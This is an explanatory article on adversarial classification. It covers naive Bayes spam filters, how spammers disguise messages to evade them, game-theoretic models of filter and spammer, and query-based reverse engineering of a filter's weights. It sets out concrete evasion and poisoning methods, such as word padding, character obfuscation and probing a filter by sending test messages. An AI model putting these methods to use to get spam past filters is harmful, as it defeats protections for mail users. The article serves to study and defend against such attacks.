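# Adversarial classification: evading classifiers, gaming decision rules, and how learners respond

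## Spam filters, evasion and the terms of the problem

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers whose inputs come from people with a stake in the result. A spam filter is the standard example. It delivers or blocks each message, and spammers reword their messages until it delivers them. Fraudsters change their habits to get past payment checks, and webmasters alter pages and links to climb search rankings. Many loan and job applicants also work on whatever a decision rule rewards, though some of them, unlike spammers, deserve the result they want. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave one of the first mathematical treatments in *Adversarial Classification*, which models the problem as a game between a filter and a spammer. Later work extended the idea to applicants and to neural networks.

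The learner is the party that trains and deploys a classifier. An attacker changes an input so that the classifier errs in the attacker's favour, and evasion is doing this to a classifier already in use. An applicant is someone who is judged by a decision rule and wants to be accepted, whether or not they deserve it. Papers on spam label a malicious input "positive", while papers on applicants use that label for an accepted one. Describing messages as flagged or passed and applicants as rejected or accepted avoids confusion.

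### How a statistical filter decides

In the late 1990s most spam filters used handwritten rules. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained a filter on examples instead. They represented each message as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a given word occurs. The program counted how often each feature occurred in junk and in legitimate mail, using 1,538 messages that had already been sorted. Using only words as features, it caught 94.3% of the junk in 251 later messages, and 97.1% of the messages it flagged were junk.

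The method goes by the name of naive Bayes. The counts give the chance of seeing a word in spam, and Bayes' theorem turns that around into the chance of spam given the word. For a message x with features x₁ to xₙ, the odds are:

P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product over all i of P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)

The method is naive because it multiplies word probabilities as if words occurred independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. They don't, since "free" and "offer" often appear together, but Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, cite several studies that found the method surprisingly effective.

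Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each feature contributes its log odds, the logarithm of how much more likely it is in spam than in legitimate mail. Suppose the word "free" occurs in 28% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages. Its presence adds ln(0.28/0.05), about 1.72, to the sum, and its absence adds ln(0.72/0.95), about −0.28. The difference, 2.0, is the word's weight. The contributions of absent words go into a constant, along with the starting odds of spam. A naive Bayes filter is therefore a linear classifier, a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold.

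The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Losing a legitimate message is usually far worse than having to delete a piece of spam. Androutsopoulos and colleagues treat blocking a legitimate message as λ times as bad as letting spam through. The filter should then flag a message only if the odds of spam exceed λ, that is, if the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). If the system deletes blocked mail unread, λ = 999 is reasonable, which gives the 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues used. If it returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, λ = 9 is reasonable, or even λ = 1 if the recipient doesn't mind making extra work for senders.

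The choice of λ can decide whether a filter is worth using. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 pieces of spam. At λ = 1 and λ = 9, the filter was clearly better than none. At λ = 999, it was better than none only with one particular number of word features, because losing one legitimate message then counted for more than letting through all 481 pieces of spam. They concluded that the filter was not safe enough for a system that deletes what it blocks.

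An invented filter with five word features and a constant illustrates the arithmetic. The constant includes the threshold, so the filter flags any message that scores above 0.

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| constant | −0.5 |
| "free" | +2.0 |
| "offer" | +1.5 |
| "meeting" | −1.2 |
| "regards" | −0.8 |
| "thesis" | −2.0 |

A message containing "free" and "offer" scores −0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.0, and the filter flags it. The filter also flags a colleague's message, "Are you free for a meeting?", which scores 0.3, though adding "regards" would lower the score to −0.5 and let it through. If the constant was set by treating both errors as equally bad (λ = 1), raising λ to 9 would lower the constant by ln 9, about 2.2. The colleague's original message would then pass easily. The "free offer" message would still be flagged, but it would score only 0.8, so the spammer would not have to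 reduce the score as much to evade the filter.

### How spammers adapted

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that a word-counting filter trained on his own mail missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Such filters spread quickly, and spammers looked for ways around them. John Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the mail-sorting program POPFile, collected their tricks in *The Spammer's Compendium*. Some disguised suspicious words by putting spaces between the letters ("M O R T G A G E"), replacing letters with digits ("V1DE0"), or splitting a word with an HTML comment that the reader's mail program doesn't display. Others added innocent text, such as white words on a white background or a long news report hidden in a bogus tag.

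Most attempts to evade spam filters failed at first. Graham (2003) argued in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can only add good words or use fewer bad ones, and that the easy ways of doing either tended to backfire. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998, because legitimate correspondents hardly ever spell it that way. Words picked at random from a dictionary were mostly neutral. Graham thought that only rewriting the whole pitch in plainer language was likely to work, but that this would take a lot of effort and make the pitch less effective at selling.

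Added words are more likely to get spam past a filter if they are chosen well. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on POPFile that Graham-Cumming presented at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he also included a web bug, a remote image that reports back to the sender when someone opens the message, and he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in each message that arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile. The attack showed that one learning program can be used to defeat another with no information except which messages arrived, though few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one inbox, and switching off remote images stops the attack.

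Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a similar effect the same year without any feedback. They padded one short spam message with 100 words, in 1,000 different versions. With words from a dictionary, the filter SpamBayes passed none of them, though it marked 978 as "unsure". With common English words, it passed 943. A rival filter, CRM114, passed none of either kind. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test messages had very little of the header information on which most filters rely heavily, so the 943 probably overstates the danger to a filter in normal use. The lack of header information does less to explain the difference between the two lists of words.

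### Change that depends on the filter

Spam would change even if no one filtered it, because the products it advertises and the terms it uses come and go. A learner can keep up with this drift by retraining on recent messages. Evasion is different because spammers choose their changes based on what the filter lets through. Dalvi and colleagues point out that learners built for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

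In the small filter above, "thesis" has a weight of −2.0 because, in past mail, people who wrote about a thesis were rarely selling anything. Once spammers learn that the filter favors the word, they add it to their messages, and it stops being a sign of legitimate mail. Retraining then raises its weight, the spammers switch to "meeting", and students' emails to their supervisors become more likely to be marked as spam. Good accuracy on last month's mail shows only how well the filter works against senders who had not yet reacted to it.

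This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The law applies as much to a lender's scoring rule as to a spam filter.

Graham was hopeful about the race because a Bayesian filter evolves along with the spam. A filter that retrains on "V1agra" soon catches it, and the speaker in FOSDEM's *Enhancing email spam detection with LLMs* (2025) still gave easy adaptation to new content as the main advantage of the Bayesian approach. But retraining only adjusts the filter to tricks spammers have already used. Choosing weights with future tricks in mind requires some model of how spammers will respond.

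### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can also go after the data from which the classifier learns. That is poisoning, although the anti-spam trade used the word more loosely, and Graham-Cumming's 2006 article applies it to plain word-stuffing as well. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, separated the two in a taxonomy with three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished classifier, for instance by probing it.
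- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs passed, while an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while for an indiscriminate attacker any success will do. This axis is a continuous range.

Pasting "thesis" into a spam message is an exploratory integrity attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a causative availability attack, in which the attacker mails a SpamBayes user messages that contain a whole dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam and gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score, so legitimate mail starts to disappear until the user turns the filter off. A small share of such messages in the training data did heavy damage. Poisoning a filter so that spam gets through can be much harder. Graham-Cumming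 tried it by flooding a filter with one-word junk messages, and needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered.

The distinction between evasion and poisoning is slightly less clear when a filter retrains automatically on incoming mail, since a message that evades it today may be a training example tomorrow. Huang and colleagues report that the known attacks by real spammers tend to be exploratory integrity attacks, meaning evasion. Poisoning has its own literature and defences, and the standard models of evasion and gaming assume that the training data is clean.

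### Four questions and the language of games

Those models differ greatly in their mathematics, but four questions are enough to tell them apart: what the person classified wants, what they give up to make a change, who knows what, and who moves first.

A spammer wants the message to pass the filter and readers to respond to it, and both outcomes are bad for the learner. Applicants' interests are less opposed to the learner's, because the learner benefits from accepting those who deserve it. An applicant can change the attributes a rule measures without changing the quality behind them, which is gaming, or by changing the quality itself, which is improvement. A model that treats everyone as a spammer cannot distinguish the two.

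The cost of a change can be money, effort or lost usefulness, and a cost function assigns a number to changing any input x into any other input x′. For spammers, lost usefulness may be most of the cost. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spammers can stay in business at that rate only because sending costs almost nothing, and a duller pitch lowers the rate further. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed larger than the effort.

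Graham rested much of his case on what spammers don't know about individual filters. If every user's filter has its own weights, spammers cannot tune a message on a copy at home, and they cannot guess which words would get it into a particular inbox (for his own it was "Lisp"). Some of these words can be found in public, which weakens the protection. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, looked at the uncommon words near his email address on public pages and found that his filter treated around 40% of them as purely innocent, though this worked less well than the 10,000 messages had. Many attackers have partial knowledge through query access, which lets them submit inputs and see only the decisions. Barreno and colleagues consider it standard security practice to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they doubt how much a learner gains by trying to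 keep the training set secret.

In Huang and colleagues' framework, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses a method of attack, possibly knowing which algorithm the defender chose.

Once all four questions are answered, a model describes a game, and a few terms from game theory come up constantly. A best response is the change that gives a party the most after costs, given what the other side has done. If a delivered message is worth v to a spammer, the best response to a fixed filter is to send the lowest-cost version that passes, provided it costs less than v. If every passing version costs more than v, the best response is to leave the message unchanged.

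Spam filtering is nearly a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. But when the filter blocks a colleague's question about a meeting, the learner loses and no spammer gains. The hours a spammer spends rewording messages also don't benefit the learner.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. There may be no such pair if each side has to make a fixed choice. For example, if a filter treats the word "thesis" as a sign of legitimate mail, spammers add it to their messages. The filter then does better to ignore the word, so spammers stop adding it, and the filter does better to trust it again. A game with this kind of cycle has an equilibrium only if the players randomise their choices.

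In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other responds after seeing that move. A learner that moves first can work out the spammers' response beforehand, and may choose a filter that is slightly less accurate on unmodified mail because it will be more accurate than the alternatives once spammers have adapted to it.

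## The cheapest disguise and a filter that expects it

Dalvi and colleagues model a short exchange. A learner deploys an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and a spammer works out the cheapest way to get each message past it. The learner then builds a second filter that allows for the spammer's changes. Both sides can calculate their replies if each knows the other's payoffs and costs.

### What each side gains and pays

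These are the payoffs from their spam experiments. They tried three different penalties for blocking a legitimate message.

| Outcome | Learner's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| legitimate message passed | 1 | 0 |
| legitimate message flagged | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |
| spam flagged | 1 | 0, minus the cost of any changes |
| spam passed | −1 | 20, minus the cost of any changes |

Measuring features may also have a cost for the learner. The experiments ignore this cost because checking whether a word occurs costs almost nothing, but it can be a major expense in a field like counter-terrorism. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the spammer Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and leaving it alone costs nothing. The cost of turning a whole message x into x′, written W(x, x′), is the sum of the costs of the separate changes.

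Let A(x) be the version of message x that the spammer sends, C the filter's decision and y the true class. Each side tries to maximise an average over all mail:

learner: average of U_C(C(A(x)), y) − measurement costs

spammer: average of U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

U_C and U_A are the payoffs in the table. For legitimate mail, A(x) = x, because legitimate senders never react to the filter in this model.

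The learner's payoffs determine the filter's threshold. At the lowest penalty, flagging is better when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. At the highest penalty, the odds must exceed 500.5. The example filter from the previous section has its threshold built into the constant, so the spammer has to lower a message's score to zero.

### Finding the cheapest disguise

The "free offer" message scores 3.0. Suppose the spammer won't change the sales pitch but can add words at a cost of 1 each. Adding "thesis" lowers the score to 1.0, "meeting" to 1.8 and "regards" to 2.2, so no single word is enough. Two of the pairs also fail, with "thesis" and "regards" lowering the score to 0.2 and "meeting" and "regards" to 1.0. Adding "thesis" and "meeting" lowers it to −0.2 and the message passes, so the cheapest disguise costs 2.

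Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage of the message. They find it with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let d(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and 0 otherwise. Let g(i, v) be the amount by which that change lowers the score. The spammer's problem is then:

minimise the sum of Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) × d(i, v)

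subject to: the sum of g(i, v) × d(i, v) is at least the score of x, and at most one d(i, v) is 1 for each feature i

This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items to pack when each has a weight and a value. The spammer chooses changes, each with a cost and an effect on the score, and needs a certain total effect for the lowest total cost. This is hard because changes can't be split. Suppose a message contains only "offer", which scores 1.0, and adding "thesis" costs 3 while adding "meeting" costs 2. "Thesis" lowers the score more per unit of cost (0.67 against 0.6), but "meeting" is enough by itself and costs less. Starting with the change that lowers the score most per unit of cost can therefore give the wrong answer. That method does work when all words cost the same, because the spammer can add the most innocent words first until the message passes.

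The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. Dynamic programming gets around this by rounding scores to whole steps and solving small versions of the problem first. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w steps using only the first i features. If w is zero or less, F is 0. If w is positive and there are no features left to use, F is infinite. In all other cases:

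F(i, w) = the minimum, over every value v of feature i, of Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) + F(i − 1, w − g(i, v))

Leaving the feature alone is one of the options, with no cost and no effect.

Measured in steps of 0.1, the "free offer" message needs a reduction of 30. "Thesis" supplies 20, "meeting" 12 and "regards" 8. Without "regards", the spammer needs both other words to reach 30, at a cost of 2. With "regards", the spammer still needs both to supply the remaining 22, and the cost rises to 3. The program keeps the option with the lower cost. The computation grows with the number of steps times the number of values that the features can take, so finer steps make the answer more accurate but take longer. With steps of 0.5, "regards" would round up from 0.8 to 1.0, and the program would wrongly accept "thesis" and "regards" as a disguise.

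The spammer uses the disguise only if it costs less than the gain from getting through, which is 20 in the experiments. Disguising the "free offer" message costs 2, so the spammer's profit is 18. The learner can sometimes tell without running the program that any disguise would cost more than the gain. This is the case when no change lowers the score by as much per unit of cost as the message's score divided by the gain.

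### The filter's reply

The learner now has to decide what to do with a message x′ that may be a disguised version of something else. Disguising doesn't alter the share of spam in the mail or the probability of seeing x′ in legitimate mail. The only quantity in the naive Bayes calculation that changes is the probability of seeing x′ in spam. To get the new value, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the original messages that the spammer would have sent as x′:

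P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

It helps to separate x′ itself from the other originals, as Dalvi and colleagues do in their equation 10:

P_A(x′ | spam) = (the sum of P(x | spam) over every other message disguised as x′) + I(x′) × P(x′ | spam)

I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ as it stands, either because the first filter already passes it or because no disguise would be worth making, and 0 otherwise. The second filter uses P_A in place of the old probability and makes the decision with the higher expected payoff.

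Suppose a message arrives with the words "free", "offer", "thesis" and "meeting". The first filter scores it −0.2 and passes it. Four originals could have led to it: the bare "free offer" message, the same message with "thesis" already in it, the same with "meeting" already in it, and the message as it arrived. If "thesis" naturally occurs in 1% of spam and "meeting" in 2%, the bare version is 99 × 49 = 4,851 times as common in spam as the four-word version. The version with only "meeting" is 99 times as common, and the version with only "thesis" is 49 times as common. Adding 1 for the four-word version itself brings the total to 5,000, so this message is 5,000 times as likely to appear in spam as the first filter calculated. That adds ln 5,000, about 8.5, to the score, raising it to 8.3, far above the threshold.

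A real filter has too many words for the learner to check every possible original message, but two facts narrow the search. First, every change in a cheapest disguise is necessary, because the spammer would skip any change the message could pass without. Second, if a message's cheapest disguise is x′, then the same message with some of the added words already in it also has x′ as its cheapest disguise. The learner can therefore undo one change at a time, note which reversals produce a message the spammer would disguise as x′, and consider only combinations of those.

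These facts also give upper and lower limits for the sum. The lower limit includes only the originals that differ from x′ by a single change. In the example, there are 99 + 49 of these, or 149 messages including x′ itself. With this limit, the score would still rise to 4.8. Dalvi and colleagues found in their experiments that the lower limit worked well enough to use for the decisions.

### Spam sent without a disguise

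Oddly, Equation 10 makes the second filter pass a spammer's bare "free offer" message as innocent. The first filter flags this message, and disguising it costs only 2, so I(x′) is 0. The message also can't be a disguised version of another, since no spammer would alter a message to produce one that the first filter flags. Both parts of the formula are therefore 0. The second filter likewise passes every other message that the first filter would have flagged and a spammer could have disguised at an acceptable cost.

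This can help legitimate senders. The colleague's message "Are you free for a meeting?" scored 0.3, and the first filter flagged it. A spammer with that message would have added another innocent word, so the second filter classifies it as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues saw fewer legitimate messages flagged. Their explanation was that spammers are unlikely to send spam unaltered, so many legitimate messages that previously looked like spam now pass.

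The benefit depends on spammers continuing to use the disguises. A spammer who knows about the second filter can send the original message and save the cost of 2. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the attacker expects an ordinary naive Bayes filter. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) describe the game as the first two steps of a sequence of best responses, in which the attacker never responds to the robust filter. Here the third step is to send messages undisguised even if the first filter would have caught them.

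A learner can avoid the problem by treating the spammer's behaviour as uncertain. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, assign a probability to each change the spammer might make, including no change. Their filter gives undisguised spam a low weight instead of ruling it out. It also flags fewer legitimate messages than naive Bayes, for the same reason as the 2004 filter.

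### Tests on two collections of mail

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two collections, Ling-Spam and Email-Data. Ling-Spam is the mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam messages. They divided each collection into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each part. Researchers still use Ling-Spam, for example in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025).

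They gave the simulated spammer three ways to change a message:

- Adding words costs 1 per word, whatever the word, so the budget is about 20 words.
- Adding words by length costs 0.1 per character, so the budget is about 200 characters. This represents a spammer who pays for every bit sent.
- Replacing words with synonyms costs 1 per replacement. The synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

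The synonym attack is meant to keep the sales pitch intact, on the assumption that a message still sells if each word means roughly what it did before. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) handles the same requirement without a list of synonyms, by representing each message as a vector and requiring the altered vector to point in nearly the same direction as the original.

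The table below shows the Ling-Spam results. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed, and the second is how many of the 2,412 legitimate messages it flagged. "Aware" refers to the second filter.

| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, spam untouched | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive, words added | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
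| Aware, words added | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive, words added by length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Aware, words added by length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Added words made the naive filter useless. At a penalty of 10, it missed all 481 spam messages. Its average payoff works out to 0.66 per message, slightly less than the 0.67 the learner would get by delivering everything. On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the naive filter's average payoff under attack was negative.

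A spammer may need far fewer than twenty words. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) let a simulated spammer add one word to each message in a different collection. The share of spam that naive Bayes missed rose from 19% to 50%.

The aware filter missed 93 pieces of spam when the spammer added words, about as many as the 94 the naive filter had missed before the attack. It missed 164 when the spammer used synonyms, even though synonyms had worked less well than added words against the naive filter. This is probably partly because a synonym is weaker evidence of tampering. A word like "thesis" is so rare in ordinary spam that finding it in a sales pitch makes a disguise very likely. Replacing one sales word with another that is only a little less common in spam raises the sum in equation 10 much less than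 adding a word like "thesis" does.

At the highest penalty, the counts give the naive filter an average payoff of 0.54 on untouched spam and the aware filter 0.89 on spam with added words. Almost all of that difference comes from one legitimate message that the naive filter flagged. One message in 2,412 is weak evidence that the aware filter is safer for legitimate mail. The evidence that it catches these particular disguises is much stronger, since it caught hundreds of messages that the naive filter missed.

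The published results don't include the aware filter's performance on untouched spam, but most of it can be worked out from equation 10. At a penalty of 10, the naive filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack. Adding words got all 387 past it, so each had a disguise worth using. The aware filter would therefore have passed all 387 if spammers had sent them unchanged. On these numbers, it does better than the naive filter only if about half or more of those messages arrive in disguise.

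*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison for an image classifier trained to resist altered images. The training lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, so it does better than the undefended classifier only if more than about 17% of the images are altered. The "aware" spam filter has a higher break-even point because it passes nearly all undisguised spam, while the image classifier loses only some accuracy on ordinary images.

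The aware filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message in each scenario, and so did the spammer's program when each added word or synonym had a fixed cost. When the cost of adding a word depended on its length, the spammer's program took about 500 milliseconds per message. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate ordinary change in the mail over time. Both did only slightly worse than when they had trained on Email-Data.

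### Repeated rounds

Real spammers and learners keep responding to each other. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a longer contest on Ling-Spam, using the attack that adds words. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and designed the next disguises to get past that model. The learner then built an aware filter against the new disguises. The spammer's model performed about as well as the filter it imitated, which Dalvi and colleagues took as support for having the spammer use it.

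The aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, by the widest margin when the penalty was 1,000. But the two sides never settled, and the learner's payoff kept alternating between two values because of the cycle already seen with "thesis". Spammers add a word until the next model stops counting it as evidence of legitimate mail, then drop it until a later model counts it that way again.

An equilibrium would avoid this cycle, but it would usually be far too hard to compute. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages. A filter can flag or pass each one, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible filters. The five words in the example give 32 messages and about 4.3 billion filters. Dalvi and colleagues consider a simplified game in which turning one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. They state that this game always has a Nash equilibrium, and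 that the time needed to find it grows only polynomially with the number of possible messages. Even so, the players would need to know the exact probability of every message.

They also doubted that an equilibrium would help much against real spammers, who don't always play optimally. They thought a game in which the sides take turns was closer to what happens in practice. Later researchers, including Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), worked out equilibria for other versions of the game.

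### Why the game is not zero-sum

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) mistakenly cites the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues as an example of early work on zero-sum games. Dalvi and colleagues give each side its own payoffs and discuss the difficulty of finding an equilibrium in "general (nonzero) sum games". In their payoff table, blocking a legitimate message lowers the learner's payoff by at least 10 and leaves the spammer's unchanged.

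A later result helps explain the mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a similar nonzero-sum game with simultaneous moves and finds it strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, meaning that the two games have the same equilibria despite their different payoffs.

The payoffs in the 2004 spam tests have this property too. The learner's results on legitimate mail depend only on the filter, and the spammer's penalty for using disguises depends only on which disguises the spammer chooses. Adding the first amount to the spammer's payoff and the second to the learner's therefore doesn't change either side's best move. With suitable signs and scaling, the two payoffs then sum to a constant.

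The equivalence no longer holds if the learner has to commit to a filter first. In the zero-sum version, the learner would gain whenever a spammer spent more on disguises, so it might choose a less accurate filter to force that spending. The learner in the 2004 model has no reason to do that. The distinction matters for Hardt and colleagues' comparison because the learner moves first in their game.

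Their main reason for setting the earlier work aside still holds. They point out that admitting a good student benefits both the student and the college. In the 2004 game, by contrast, only spammers change anything, and letting their messages through never benefits the learner.

Samsinger and colleagues make a different mistake about the same paper. They say that Dalvi and colleagues model a game with simultaneous moves and solve it for a Nash equilibrium. But the integer program finds the spammer's best response to a filter already in use, and the 2004 paper leaves open whether equilibria exist in the general game.

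### What the results depend on

The experiments test the aware filter under ideal conditions, because the simulated spammer used the same costs, naive Bayes model and rule for choosing disguises that the filter assumed. The 93 missed messages are therefore the filter's result when it has predicted the attacker exactly.

Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the prediction is wrong. They used 4,601 messages, 1,813 of them spam, and allowed the spammer to add at most one of 54 words. One filter used a fixed value for the spammer's estimate of each message's chance of being flagged. The other treated that estimate as uncertain. When the spammer's actual estimates were close to the fixed values, the two filters did about equally well, provided the second didn't allow for too much uncertainty. As the estimates moved further from those values, the first filter lost accuracy, while the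 second stayed above 89% in every setting. That test favored the second filter because the errors came from the same kind of distribution it assumed. With errors from a different distribution, its accuracy still stayed above 87%.

Other ways of hardening a filter also vary in how well they cope with an unexpected attacker. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested several hardened classifiers against attacks other than the ones they were designed to resist. On spam, only two did better than an ordinary classifier. Those two spread their weights more evenly across words, so a spammer had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. That makes evasion harder even when the learner can't predict which words the spammer will choose.

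The aware filter needs a more exact prediction of what the spammer will do, so the learner has to know what each change costs the spammer and how much a delivered message is worth. If a delivered message is worth 1.5 but the learner assumes it is worth 20, the learner will expect a disguise that the spammer has no reason to use. The "free offer" message then arrives unchanged, and the aware filter lets it through, although the first filter would have caught it.

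The spammer needs to know the first filter's word weights, its threshold and the list of words it checks. Dalvi and colleagues accept that neither side is likely to have complete information, but think each could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek say it is unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and ask instead how much an attacker could find out by testing messages against it.

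## What an attacker learns by querying the filter

A spammer who doesn't know a filter's weights can open an account the filter protects, send messages to that account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many such tests an attacker needs. The number can be fairly small, because the attacker only has to find one message that gets through with few changes to the original spam, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter.

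### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with two messages, one that the filter flags and one that it passes. The attacker also has an ideal message, which for a spammer is the best sales pitch, and a cost function a(x) for sending x instead. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, of a classifier c is the lowest cost of any message that c passes:

MAC(c, a) = the minimum of a(x) over every x that c passes

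Dalvi and colleagues' spammer uses the filter's weights to calculate the lowest cost of getting a message past it. Lowd and Meek's attacker has to find this cost by querying the filter, a task they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if a single method finds a lowest-cost message that passes, for every classifier and cost function in those sets. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the method guarantees only a cost of at most k times the minimum, the classifiers are ACRE k-learnable.

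Adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) has a different goal from ordinary learning. In the standard theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives random examples from some distribution and must classify nearly all further examples from it correctly. ACRE involves no distribution. An attacker can be wrong about most of the filter and still succeed by finding one message that gets through and is close to the one they wanted to send.

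A filter's decisions can also be easy to predict even when the best message that gets past it is hard to find. If a filter passes only two of all possible messages, predicting "flagged" every time will almost always be right, unless those two messages are common. But an attacker who starts with the message that is less useful to them can find the other only through a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

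Attackers also choose their own examples, which can save a lot of work. Locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 random examples, but only ten tests if each one halves the remaining range. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes classifiers that a program can learn exponentially faster by making up inputs than by choosing them from a fixed pool. Made-up inputs may look unnatural and be hard to interpret, so researchers have often considered them impractical. This matters less to a spammer, because a filter returns a decision on any text, even nonsense.

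Assuming that the attacker already has a message the filter passes is mild for spam, because any ordinary letter will do. The assumption would matter more if passed inputs were rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers a fixed pool in which only a fraction p of the examples lies on one side of a linear boundary. Finding the first of these examples takes about 1/p queries and helps little in finding the next.

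### Features that can take any value

Suppose an attacker can raise or lower every feature a linear filter uses by any amount, with a fixed penalty per unit of change. The attacker takes a message the filter flags and changes its features one at a time to match a message the filter passes, querying the filter after each change. With n features, the decision must flip within n queries, and the feature that flips it must have nonzero weight.

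The attacker then uses binary search to adjust that feature until the message is almost exactly on the threshold, and changes the feature by one unit to move the message off it. From there, the attacker uses a line search on each of the other features to find how far that feature has to move to flip the decision again. A feature with twice the weight has to move only half as far, so the attacker can work out the relative weights from these distances.

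In the end the attacker changes only one feature. Scores and costs are both sums over features, so changing the feature with the most weight per unit of cost lowers the score at the least cost. If the words in the example filter were continuous quantities, adding 1.5 units of "thesis" at a cost of 1 per unit would cancel the "free offer" message's score of 3.0, and no mixture of changes would have a lower cost. Because the measurements are approximate, the attacker may pick a feature slightly worse than the best one. Lowd and Meek prove that the cost is still within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero, and that a smaller ε adds few queries.

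### Swapping words

Most spam filters use yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains the word "thesis", so an attacker can't change a feature by a fractional amount. The attacker has to combine words without knowing how much weight the filter gives each one.

Even finding out which words matter is hard. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing a given word can flip the decision on at least one message. In their proof, the filter's threshold is a whole number, and so is the weight of every word except one, which weighs between 0 and 1. That word can flip the decision only if the weights of some set of the other words add up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset sum problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

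If the attacker only wants to make as few changes to the ideal message as possible, it doesn't need to know which words matter. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from the passed message and moves it towards the ideal one. It undoes any change that isn't needed to pass the filter, and it replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. Each successful step reduces the number of changes by one. The procedure stops when neither kind of step works.

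With the example filter, suppose the ideal message is "free, offer" and the passed message is "meeting, thesis", which scores −3.7. The two messages differ in four words.

| Step tried | Message sent | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| restore "free" | free, meeting, thesis | −1.7 | passed |
| restore "offer" | free, offer, meeting, thesis | −0.2 | passed |
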